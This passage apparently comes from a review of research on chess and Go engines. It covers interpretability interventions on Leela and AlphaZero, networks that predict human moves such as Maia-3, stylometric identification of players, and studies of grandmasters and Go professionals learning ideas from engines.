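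The most surprising result came from removing White's own pawn on g2, which stands in front of the king and plays no part in the checkmate. This raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but switching off the feature that marks it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela overvalued its defences, which made it more likely to miss the immediate win.

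Switching off the pawn feature changed Leela's raw move scores, which it later converts into probabilities, mostly by lowering those of the alternatives to checkmate. The checkmate's score rose from 2.04 to 3.53, while the pawn capture's fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and the other queen capture's fell from 1.95 to −2.24. Without the pawn, White's king is more exposed, so a move that does not end the game is riskier. If the alternatives also win while the pawn is there, the training objective does little to favor the checkmate over them.

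As in the forgotten puzzles, information about defence competes with a winning attack in this case. The position comes from a different Leela network, and the researchers chose it to illustrate their method. This single example shows that particular features affected a particular choice, but it can't show a general tendency towards caution.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind Leela's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two moves shared only about 7% of their combined features, and under 2% when Leela was confident. Leela seems to evaluate the two moves largely separately. An intervention that weakens one move may therefore barely affect the other, so researchers need to measure the effects on both.

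An earlier attempt to find features relied only on correlation. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) compared positions from the best line Leela's search had found with positions from worse lines. It separated features common to both lines from features that differed, in the hope that the differing features would reveal Leela's plans.

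Poupart found one feature that seemed related to the safety of pieces and another to threats by rooks. But a probe that used the differing features to tell good lines from bad ones was right about only 57.5% of the lines it labelled good. Poupart did not alter the features to see whether Leela's moves changed, so the study does not show that Leela uses these features to plan.

### Reading ladders in Go

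In Go, a ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending the group to escape. The group zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches a friendly stone, it usually escapes; otherwise, the whole group is lost. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore make starting the chase a very good move or a very bad one.

Leela Zero, the Go program that plays only to win, has to carry information about that stone across its network to judge a ladder without search. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) identifies a very small set of components that cause this judgement. Unlike Poupart's correlations, this is evidence that the network uses the information. Judging a ladder is a skill rather than a style, since a ladder either works or fails. But an expert who credits Leela Zero with seeing that a ladder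 works is describing something that specific parts of the network compute.

Du also found that checkerboard patterns across the board carry information about the position's value, and that the board's top edge carries information about the probability of passing. Neither arrangement matches how people describe the game, so a search guided only by players' concepts could easily have missed both.

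## Models that predict the moves of human players

Changing a network's activations can show what causes its moves, but any claim about style also requires knowing whether another player of the same strength would have moved differently. For human players, researchers can make this comparison with networks that predict which move a person of a given rating will play in a given position.

Such a network gives every legal move a probability. Suppose it predicts that players rated 1800 will sacrifice a piece in 10% of certain positions, and one 1800-rated player does so in 20% of them. That player sacrifices twice as often as similar players would in the same positions. A count of sacrifices alone would not show whether the player likes them or just reaches more positions where players often sacrifice.

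The usual score for these networks is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most probable move is the one the person played. Nobody expects 100%, because the same person may play a different move when a position comes up again. A finer score is log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move played. It improves (falls) when that probability rises from 10% to 30%, even if the network still gives another move a higher probability.

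### From Maia to Maia-3

Maia, released in 2020, was a set of networks, each trained on games by players in one rating range. Maia-2 replaced them in 2024 with a single network that takes ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which was trained on blitz games (a fast form of chess) played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Most online players have middling ratings, so the researchers resampled the games to represent all skill levels equally. They also left out moves made under time pressure.

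Maia-3 receives the ratings of both players. It represents a rating k as a mixture of two lists of numbers, both learned in training:

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.7, so the mixture is 70% weak and 30% strong.

The test set contained 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. It excluded the first ten moves of each game, which a network can easily memorise, and positions after either player's clock had dropped below 30 seconds. Allie, in the table below, is an earlier program that processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model processes text.

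| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia and Maia-2 take only the current position as input, while Maia-3 also takes the previous seven, which improved its predictions substantially. Apart from a few details such as castling rights and repetitions, earlier positions don't affect which move is best. They improve the predictions because they contain information about the player, such as a plan the player is following or a weakness they have shown.

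Monroe and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to reproduce the choices of Leela's search. The full Leela engine was more than 100 Elo points stronger with this network than with an older type. The same design can therefore imitate humans or form part of a superhuman engine, depending on whose moves it learns from.

### When the clock looks like a preference

None of the three Maia versions takes the clock into account. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two smaller networks with Maia-3's design on the same games. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on the last eight moves, while the other received zeros in their place.

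On about 1.5 million moves from May 2026, the clock information raised accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.2% overall, but from 56.6% to 59.1% when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. The gain was also larger for stronger players, perhaps because they manage their time more systematically. The gain also grew under time pressure in three further pairs of networks with different random seeds.

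Positions that arise in time trouble differ from other positions, so the researchers also kept the positions the same and changed only the time inputs. The table shows how often the moves from each source were blunders when the human player had less than 5% of their time left.

| Source of the moves | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with a clock, real times | 11.4% |
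| Network with a clock, inputs changed to ample time | 9.0% |
| Network without a clock | 9.5% |

Dziwniel and Lu tested only one network of each kind. But both rows for the network with a clock come from the same network and the same boards, so only the time inputs can explain the difference between them.

A player who is average in every way except for often running short of time would blunder in those positions about two percentage points more often than the network without a clock predicts, and might seem reckless. A habit of exchanging pieces could also come from having no time to calculate. A difference from the baseline is evidence of a preference only if the baseline accounts for the conditions in which the player chose.

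Dziwniel and Lu also compared a larger version of their network with Maia-3 itself. Their network was 1.3 percentage points more accurate overall and 4.9 points more accurate in severe time trouble. Replacing its time inputs with those from random positions removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points. The comparison puts Maia-3 at a disadvantage because it was never trained on positions in severe time trouble. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, the larger network led by only 0.4 points.

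For an engine, the closest equivalent of thinking time is the amount of search. Leela's policy rejected many sacrifices that the full engine played after examining a few dozen positions. Comparing one engine's quick games with another's slow ones could therefore make a difference in search look like a difference in preference.

### Recognising a player from their games

Stylometry traditionally identifies authors by their writing habits. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to chess. A network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training makes these lists more similar for games by the same player and less similar for games by different players. To identify a player, the researchers averaged the lists from 100 of that player's unlabelled games and looked for the closest match among the averages of known players.

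They compared this with a simple method that uses only the first five of the available moves. The table shows how often each method identified the right player. None of these players' games had been used in training.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Moves available | Network | Five moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | Whole game | 98% | 93% |
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | From move 15 | 86% | 24% |
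| 408 top online players | 2,157 | From move 15 | 31% | 4% |

People repeat the openings they have memorised, and five moves are enough to identify most players, so the 98% is weaker evidence of individual habits in unfamiliar positions than the 86%. Differences in skill don't explain the network's accuracy. Among players rated around 1900, it was right 93% of the time, though having fewer candidates also made that task easier.

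Removing the first moves does not fully remove the opening's influence, however, because the opening shapes later positions. The lists computed from move 15 onwards still grouped players by their favourite first move. When the researchers split one player's games by whether White had begun with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the average lists for the two groups were typically as far apart as those of different people. The network may therefore recognise players partly by the kinds of position they reach.

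The lower figure for top players may have several causes. The network had trained only on amateurs' games, and the top players' games tended to be faster. Frisoni and colleagues add that grandmasters have broad repertoires and often play the same precise moves as each other, which would leave fewer habits to detect.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, argue mathematically that a player's style can be identified from their games. They record a game as a sequence of measurements, including the complexity of each position and the quality of each move, and define a player's style as a probability distribution over such sequences. Under certain conditions, any two different styles differ in the averages of a particular family of features, so enough games will distinguish them.

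These features capture the order of events as well as totals. For example, two players can have the same average accuracy while only one plays better just after the position becomes complicated, which may be a sign of engine help. Turk and Polson tested their method on simulated players.

This definition of style does not refer to what a player is trying to achieve, so style in this sense can be identified even though many different rewards fit the same moves. The definition also leaves out much of what happens on the board, so two players with different plans but the same pattern of complexity and accuracy would count as having the same style.

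### Models of individual players

Predicting a person's next move is harder than recognising the person. The first models of individual players were made by fine-tuning Maia, or continuing its training on one player's games. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy by four to five percentage points but required at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia was often more accurate.

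Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed per player to about 20. They first gave Maia-2 a separate list of numbers for each of many players with long records. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar of these known players and combines their lists into a new one. Training then adjusts only the new list. With 20 games per player, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points over Maia-2, to 53.2%.

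From about 20 games, the second network could pick the right person out of 1,100 known players 89% of the time, but a similar number of games improved predictions of a player's moves by less than two points.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose two players face a choice between a sharp move and a quiet one of equal value in one position out of ten. The first player picks the sharp move 55% of the time, and the second picks it 45% of the time. Knowing who is playing raises prediction accuracy from 50% to 55% in those positions, which is only half a percentage point overall. But in 100 games of 40 moves each, the choice comes up 400 times. The first player makes about 220 sharp moves and the second about 180, and chance usually shifts these totals by only about 10. Guessing the first player when the total is above 200 and the second when it is below will be right about 98%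 of the time.

Carlson's program Matilda separates individual habits from skill more carefully. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. A list of 32 numbers for each player can adjust the probabilities further. These lists reduced log loss by only 0.4% for players rated above 2500. They explained 16% of the variation in those players' ratings, so they mostly encode something other than strength.

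The individual lists helped most at the bottom of the rating scale, where they reduced log loss by 1.4%. Carlson attributes this to weaker players having the widest range of moves that seem reasonable to them. Some of these individual differences may be recurring mistakes, which are habits rather than choices among reasonable moves.

Stockfish's evaluations improved predictions more for the strongest players. Above a rating of 3000, the network that received them had 9.6% lower log loss than an otherwise identical network that did not. They helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a move that failed for tactical reasons and the player had avoided it.

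Carlson found something similar in Go. Information from an engine's search improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%, but did not improve predictions of amateurs' moves. The improvement was almost as large for games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals could study with superhuman programs, so it probably did not come from professionals memorising engine moves.

Some of the difference between a top player and the human baseline is therefore just calculation that the baseline lacks. This fits the objective account of style. The problem would be far worse for a superhuman engine, because comparing it with a human baseline would count every strong move that people overlook as part of its style. Setting Maia-3's rating input to 3500 would not solve this, because Carlson found its ratings unreliable above about 2600.

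### Measures that compare patterns of moves

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) studied 16 leading players, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Mikhail Tal. They gave each player a separate list of numbers in Maia-2 and trained only those lists. Average accuracy in predicting the players' moves rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. Alekhine's model improved by 1.4 points, while the model of the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen became slightly worse.

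The researchers argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style because it penalises natural variation, so they also compared overall patterns of moves. They described each move by the board before and after it, which takes 2,304 numbers, and compressed this description into a point on a flat map. They then divided the map into 225 cells and counted the share of a player's moves in each cell. To compare two sets of shares, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

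JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all the cells. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the players have no cells in common. If one player's moves split evenly between two cells and another's split 85% to 15%, the divergence would be about 0.10.

The divergence between two sets of games by the same player was at most 0.069, while that between different players was at least 0.101, so the measure separated all 16 players. Knowing who was playing had, however, barely improved the predictions.

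The map includes the board before each move, so players who use different openings will occupy different cells even if they would choose the same moves in the same positions. The players also come from different periods, and some from the same era had relatively similar patterns. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that changes in opening theory may explain part of the separation.

Their comparison of models and players avoids this problem because the models chose moves in positions from the player's own games. The average divergence from the player fell from 0.159 for Maia-2 to 0.141 for the individual models. Adding a search reduced it to 0.101, but accuracy fell sharply, to 26.3%. This is hard to call a better imitation, and the researchers warn that search may only have smoothed out the pattern. Even with search, the average model was about as far from its player as the two most similar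 players were from each other.

Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, compare what players do in matching situations. A network sorts positions into groups, called states. For each state s that both players reached, the measure finds the distance D(s) between their distributions of moves, scaled so that the average distance is 1. The similarity of the two players is then

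Σ exp(−D(s)) / (number of states that either player reached)

Each shared state adds 1 if the players chose moves in the same proportions there, and less if they didn't. Suppose two players reached ten states between them, shared four, and scored 0.5 in each of those. The scores add up to 2, and dividing by the ten states gives a similarity of 0.2. A variant divides by the number of shared states instead, which gives 0.5. The variant ignores differences in which states the players reach, so it comes closer to measuring only how they choose moves.

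The researchers tested several such measures on 200 Go players, using 100 games to identify each player and another 100 for comparison. The best measures identified the right player 97% of the time, whether they used whole games or only the first ten moves. With just one game, their accuracy was at most about 3%.

Openings probably account for much of this success too. With the finest grouping of positions and 25 games per player, accuracy was 75.0% from the first ten moves and 75.5% from whole games. Detailed positions seldom recur after the opening, so later moves added little to compare. The players also ranged widely in strength, which may have made some easier to tell apart.

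### How Maia-2 simulates a weaker player

The same network can produce very different habits without any change to its training objective. Jiao and colleagues trained probes that could detect concepts such as threats in Maia-2's activations, even at rating settings where it blundered. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others, so Maia-2 encodes these concepts in much the same way whichever player it is simulating.

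Retraining only the final layer had recovered most of the strong moves at the lowest settings. That layer might have learned to correct weak play, so the researchers trained another version only on activations from the highest setting. At settings below 1200, this version still raised the share of best moves from 14% to 80%. A layer trained only on the highest setting could therefore use the low-setting activations almost unchanged.

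The researchers trained a separate, specialised layer for each concept, such as a threat to a particular piece. On positions involving other concepts, these layers mostly gave worse results than the original Maia-2, so retraining had not just made the network better at chess in general.

The researchers also tried steering Maia-2. They trained another network to break its activations into simpler patterns, then strengthened the patterns associated with the concept that mattered in each position. At the lowest settings, Maia-2 chose the best move 43% of the time, compared with 16% when they strengthened random patterns. The share of moves that failed to deal with the concept, for example by leaving a threatened piece undefended, fell from 94% to 49%. The probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average.

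Steering thus changed how strongly Maia-2's choice of move depended on information already present in the model. The results apply to positions in which Maia-2 finds the best move at high rating settings, and to concepts that can be checked on the current board. They may not extend to long-term plans, and Jiao and colleagues don't rule out that the rating input also weakens Maia-2's play in other ways.

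If Maia-2 leaves its queen under attack at a low rating setting, it does so because it has learned that players with that rating often leave the queen there. The move does not mean that the model values the queen less.

### Recognising an engine without knowing its objective

The individual model of Alekhine was trained only to predict the moves he played, with no reward for winning. If it attacks, it does so because Alekhine attacked in similar positions. No stylometric test could distinguish a perfect imitator from Alekhine, even though he played to win and the imitator was trained to predict his moves.

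A model that imitates human players may still represent winning chances, since these help to predict the moves of someone who is trying to win. Maia-3 has a second output that predicts the result of the game. But a player's style can't show whether the player uses such estimates to choose its own moves or only to predict someone else's.

Researchers have applied these methods almost entirely to people, and no published study appears to have used them to tell superhuman chess or Go engines apart. The closest tests involve agents for simpler games. Lin and colleagues tested their measures on 20 trained agents in each of seven Atari games, and identified the right agent more than 90% of the time from less than half a game.

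They also trained one agent to play the number puzzle 2048 and saved a copy after every million games. Using their best measures, they could identify which of the ten copies had played a given game with 98.9% accuracy. All ten came from the same training run, so recognisable differences in play need not reflect different training objectives. But the copies may have differed in strength, so the differences may not be purely stylistic.

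The AlphaZero runs that usually played different replies to the Ruy Lopez would make a better test, because they shared a reward and a training procedure. A measure based on openings would quickly tell these runs apart. To find out whether they also differ later in the game, researchers would need to start their games from the same varied set of positions, well past the opening.

The baseline for such a study should come from engines rather than people. Researchers could train a network to predict the moves of several engines of similar strength, with the amount of search as an input in place of clock time. They could then add a list of numbers for each engine and measure how much these numbers improve the network's predictions in new positions. To separate style from strength, they would count only positions where an independent engine rates the two best moves as nearly equal.

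Frisoni and colleagues trained some networks on individual grandmasters and others on random selections from the same pool of games. A similar control would be useful for lists fitted to individual engines. If lists fitted to random selections of engine games improved predictions as much, the engine-specific lists would not be capturing the engines' styles.

*Amadeus* (2026) uses a more demanding test for models of people. It withholds all the games that a group of players played against one another, has their individual models play each other, and compares the resulting games with the real ones. Applied to engines, this test could show whether a model still reproduces an engine's style against an opponent it has not seen that engine face.

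To connect an engine's style to its objective, researchers would have to vary the objective. They could train several copies with the usual reward and several with a modified one, such as a lower value for draws, using different random seeds. If the copies' styles grouped by reward, the features shared within each group would probably come from the objective. If each copy had a recognisable style but the styles did not group by reward, the differences would more likely be habits that each copy had acquired by chance.

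## Experts learning new ideas from engines

A model can recognise a player's style without capturing why the player prefers those moves. Teaching a style to someone else is harder. If researchers could extract an idea from AlphaZero, and a grandmaster could use it in new positions after seeing a few examples, the idea would probably be more than an observer's interpretation of the games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with four leading grandmasters. Earlier probing studies had mostly searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that already had names, but Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that people might lack. They gave AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of such knowledge. They published a journal version in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

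### Finding a concept in the lines AlphaZero rejects

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector with one entry for each activation in a layer. A linear probe uses the same kind of vector, but training a probe requires positions that someone has already labelled, whereas Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's search instead of labels.

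The search examines many lines of play from a position and prefers one of them. The researchers assume that it prefers this line because the line contains more of some concept than the alternatives do. If so, the concept's vector should give a higher score to the activations along the chosen line, z⁺, than to those along a rejected line, z⁻. They look for the vector that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every move t and every rejected line j

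As in the earlier probes, keeping ‖v‖₁ small leaves most of v's entries at zero. The rejected lines branch off at different points, so v has to distinguish the chosen line from several alternatives. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

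A vector of zeros satisfies these conditions as literally stated, so a working version has to require some minimum difference between the scores. Suppose, in an invented example, that this minimum is 1 and the layer has only three activations. After the first move, the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by 1, 0 and 4. After the second move, the differences are 1, 0 and −2. The third activation separates the lines best at first, but after the second move it is lower for the chosen line. The smallest vector that satisfies both conditions is (1, 0, 0), so the concept is whatever the first activation encodes.

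The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In AlphaZero's nineteenth layer, the vectors for individual types of piece met their conditions on 99% of new examples, compared with 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's features. For the pieces, ten examples were often enough.

Without labels, the method produces many vectors of little interest. A few lines of play only weakly constrain the thousands of numbers in a real layer's vector. Schut and colleagues expected many of the vectors to represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position.

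### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could improve another player, starting with an earlier version of AlphaZero.

For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the chosen line scores higher on the concept's vector than a rejected line. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

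Students taught with prototypes improved more than those taught with random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, their play on the concept's test positions matched that of AlphaZero versions with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. They also improved more than the other students on random positions, so part of the benefit did not depend on the particular concept. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

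The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. From each set they extracted basis vectors u, the directions in which the activations vary. They then measured how well k of these directions could reconstruct the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

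Each minimum is the error left after choosing the best coefficients β or γ. The score is positive if the concept can be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Players may know a concept that is rare in human games but seldom get the chance to use it. The researchers also report that, in layer 19 of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games, although the raw boards were about equally varied. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new. But the network trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may simply make finer distinctions among positions of that kind.

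### Does amplifying a concept change the move?

A vector that fits the chosen lines could still have no influence on AlphaZero's choices. To test for an effect, Schut and colleagues amplified concepts by replacing a layer's activations z with

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original to replace, and β sets the size of the push towards the concept. They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles that people have sorted by theme, with 100 puzzles per theme. Amplifying a theme's vector could make AlphaZero's policy solve more of that theme's puzzles. The gain was largest for the vectors that had been most accurate on new examples.

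This is a causal intervention, like the steering of Leela, and it suggests that the method can find directions that AlphaZero's policy uses. But the themes came from people, so the result is only indirect evidence about the concepts later taught to grandmasters. The formula also shrinks the original activations as it adds the concept. With the best β, 0.01, an α of 0.5 halves the activations and adds a concept vector only 0.5% as long as they were originally. Adding a random vector of the same length instead would show how much of the gain came from the concept. The test also left out search, which can change the move that the policy favors.

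### The grandmaster study

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world title holders. Kramnik had assessed AlphaZero's development in the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that the others did not see, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the players chose a move in each puzzle and described their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

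| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The first three players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58% and from 25 to 42%. The fourth player's score rose from 38 to 44% in the preprint, which would make the final score 7 out of 16, but it is 7 out of 15, or 47%, in the journal version. Each player saw 24 to 31 different puzzles. Schut and colleagues report 36 to 48, which seems to include the puzzles repeated in the second phase.

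Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If teaching had no effect and improvements and declines were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report in the journal version that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight improvements, two declines and three ties with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error if the true figure is close to that minimum, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

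The players had seen the answers to the first set of puzzles, so the researchers used different ones after teaching. They divided the puzzles between the two sets at random, so neither set should be easier on average. But with only four puzzles per concept, one set could well be easier by chance.

A bigger problem is that there was no control group, since all four players received the teaching. Someone who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's answers knows that the natural move is often wrong and that a slow, strange one may be right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the improvement, though they think players this strong are less susceptible because they routinely look for surprising moves. The AI students were compared with a suitable control, training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. An equivalent for the grandmasters would have been to show them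 AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts and see whether they improved as much.

Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero can also understate or overstate what a player understood. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another, and their answers were marked wrong. A player could get full credit for choosing the right first move for a different reason.

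### One concept learned and one missed

The clearest success involved a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the first four puzzles but two of the last four.

In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The only gain was that Black's pawn now stood on h6. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square. Another early puzzle began with a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn advance in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

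After being taught, the same player found a bishop move that forced an enemy rook into a passive position before White started play on the other side of the board. In the second success, the player found a bishop move that discouraged White from advancing a pawn.

Schut and colleagues admit that what all these moves have in common may not be immediately clear, and their description of the concept would fit much strong chess. The grandmaster may have recognised the pattern without being able to name it, or may have found two good bishop moves by ordinary analysis.

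A grandmaster failed to apply another concept, which involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material, to a later puzzle. In the first phase, the grandmaster correctly chose to push a pawn on the king's side. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player noted that White was in no hurry and summarized the idea as "compensation, zero counterplay". In the later puzzle, AlphaZero was again a pawn down and advanced its rook's pawn on the queen's side. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black's rook could defend the extra pawn. AlphaZero rated the rook as misplaced there and continued the advance.

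This player could explain the principle but did not apply it when a concrete objection came up. The player may have struggled to judge how much the space was worth in that position. If so, a general description such as "values activity over material" describes AlphaZero's moves accurately but leaves out the most important part of its judgement.

Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons why grandmasters play differently from AlphaZero. People learn rules for the opening, such as getting the king to safety, that affect which ideas they consider. They also have limited time and energy, so they often simplify a winning position, while nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards a quick win. In a drawn position, a human may complicate the game in the hope of a mistake, but AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself. On this view, much of AlphaZero's apparent patience comes from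 its objective and training conditions, which is consistent with the objective account of style.

### An experiment with a simpler idea

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment outside chess that provides stronger evidence of learning. The researchers asked 1,155 people to earn points by making ten moves through a network of linked nodes. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a learning program found the strategy within five minutes.

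The participants formed 30 groups, each with five generations of players, and players in each later generation learned by watching someone from the previous one. In half the groups, the first generation included three machine players. The other half were entirely human, as a control. Of the 600 people in the human-only groups, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 groups that started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation.

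Every network was new, so nobody could succeed by memorising a path. In the groups with machines, about 30% to 50% of the later players also described the strategy in writing, although they knew the next generation would not read it. These players could state the principle as well as copy the behaviour.

Accepting a loss now for a larger gain later resembles a chess sacrifice, but this task was designed so that the sacrifice was always right. A chess player also needs to know when not to make one. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a simple, useful idea from a machine, but it doesn't show that grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas, whose value depends much more on the position.

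### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger test, since nearly all professionals now study with programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo to compare the player's move with the one it preferred:

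quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move has a quality of 97. Average move quality barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

The researchers also recorded when each game first departed from every earlier game in their collection. This point tends to come later as the collection grows, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier. The table compares the quality of these first new moves with that of all other moves, before and after AlphaGo. The figures adjust for differences between players and stages of the game, with the quality of other moves before AlphaGo set at zero.

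| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, leaving familiar paths cost a professional about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances. Afterwards it cost only about 0.1.

Professionals could have improved by memorising KataGo's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement that memory could not easily explain. About 40% of the players' moves matched the program's choice, and the other 60% had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended moves. The increase in novelty remained when the researchers left out new moves that matched the program's choice, and when they added 600,000 moves by a program to the earlier games.

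These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. They are weaker evidence against copying in general, because a player can learn a pattern for one corner and use it even when the full board position is new. KataGo also evaluated the play, so if professionals who study with such programs have absorbed some of the programs' biases, those biases will count as improvements.

A competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show only a minimal effect on human performance. The gain is only 0.6 percentage points per move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If these gains simply added up, they would total about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

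There is also some evidence that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

### More complicated games

Players can make better moves without changing their style. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to style, which is how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and noted how the predictions changed. They linked two groups of stones, or a group and a contested area, if the predictions for both tended to shift together. Links were stronger between neighbours.

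They define the tension of a position as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows as more areas become tied together. Two groups linked at a strength of 0.5 have a tension of 0.5, while three groups all linked to one another at that strength have a tension of 1. They then added up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

Professional Go games after 2016 had more tension than earlier ones, but slightly less than Leela Zero's games. Among human players, tension falls from beginners to experts, so greater skill alone would not explain the increase. Beginners create tension through crowded local fights, while professionals create it by leaving several distant areas unsettled.

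The timing only partly supports the claim in the study's title that AI caused the change. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with programs such as Crazy Stone, one of the first to use Monte Carlo tree search. The word "handle" also overstates how well professionals coped, because they still made more errors as fights accumulated in the middle game, while tournament programs' error rates stayed low.

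Professionals do not seem to have copied the simplest habits of those tournament programs, which play nearer the edge, further from the previous move and less often in contact with the opponent's stones. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three. But Leela Zero's habits were already close to human ones, so players who studied with a program like it would have had few such differences to copy. Professionals seem to have adopted a broad feature of engine play, leaving areas unsettled, without its most visible details. They could have done so by understanding why this helps, or by copying many individual moves that happen to leave areas unsettled.

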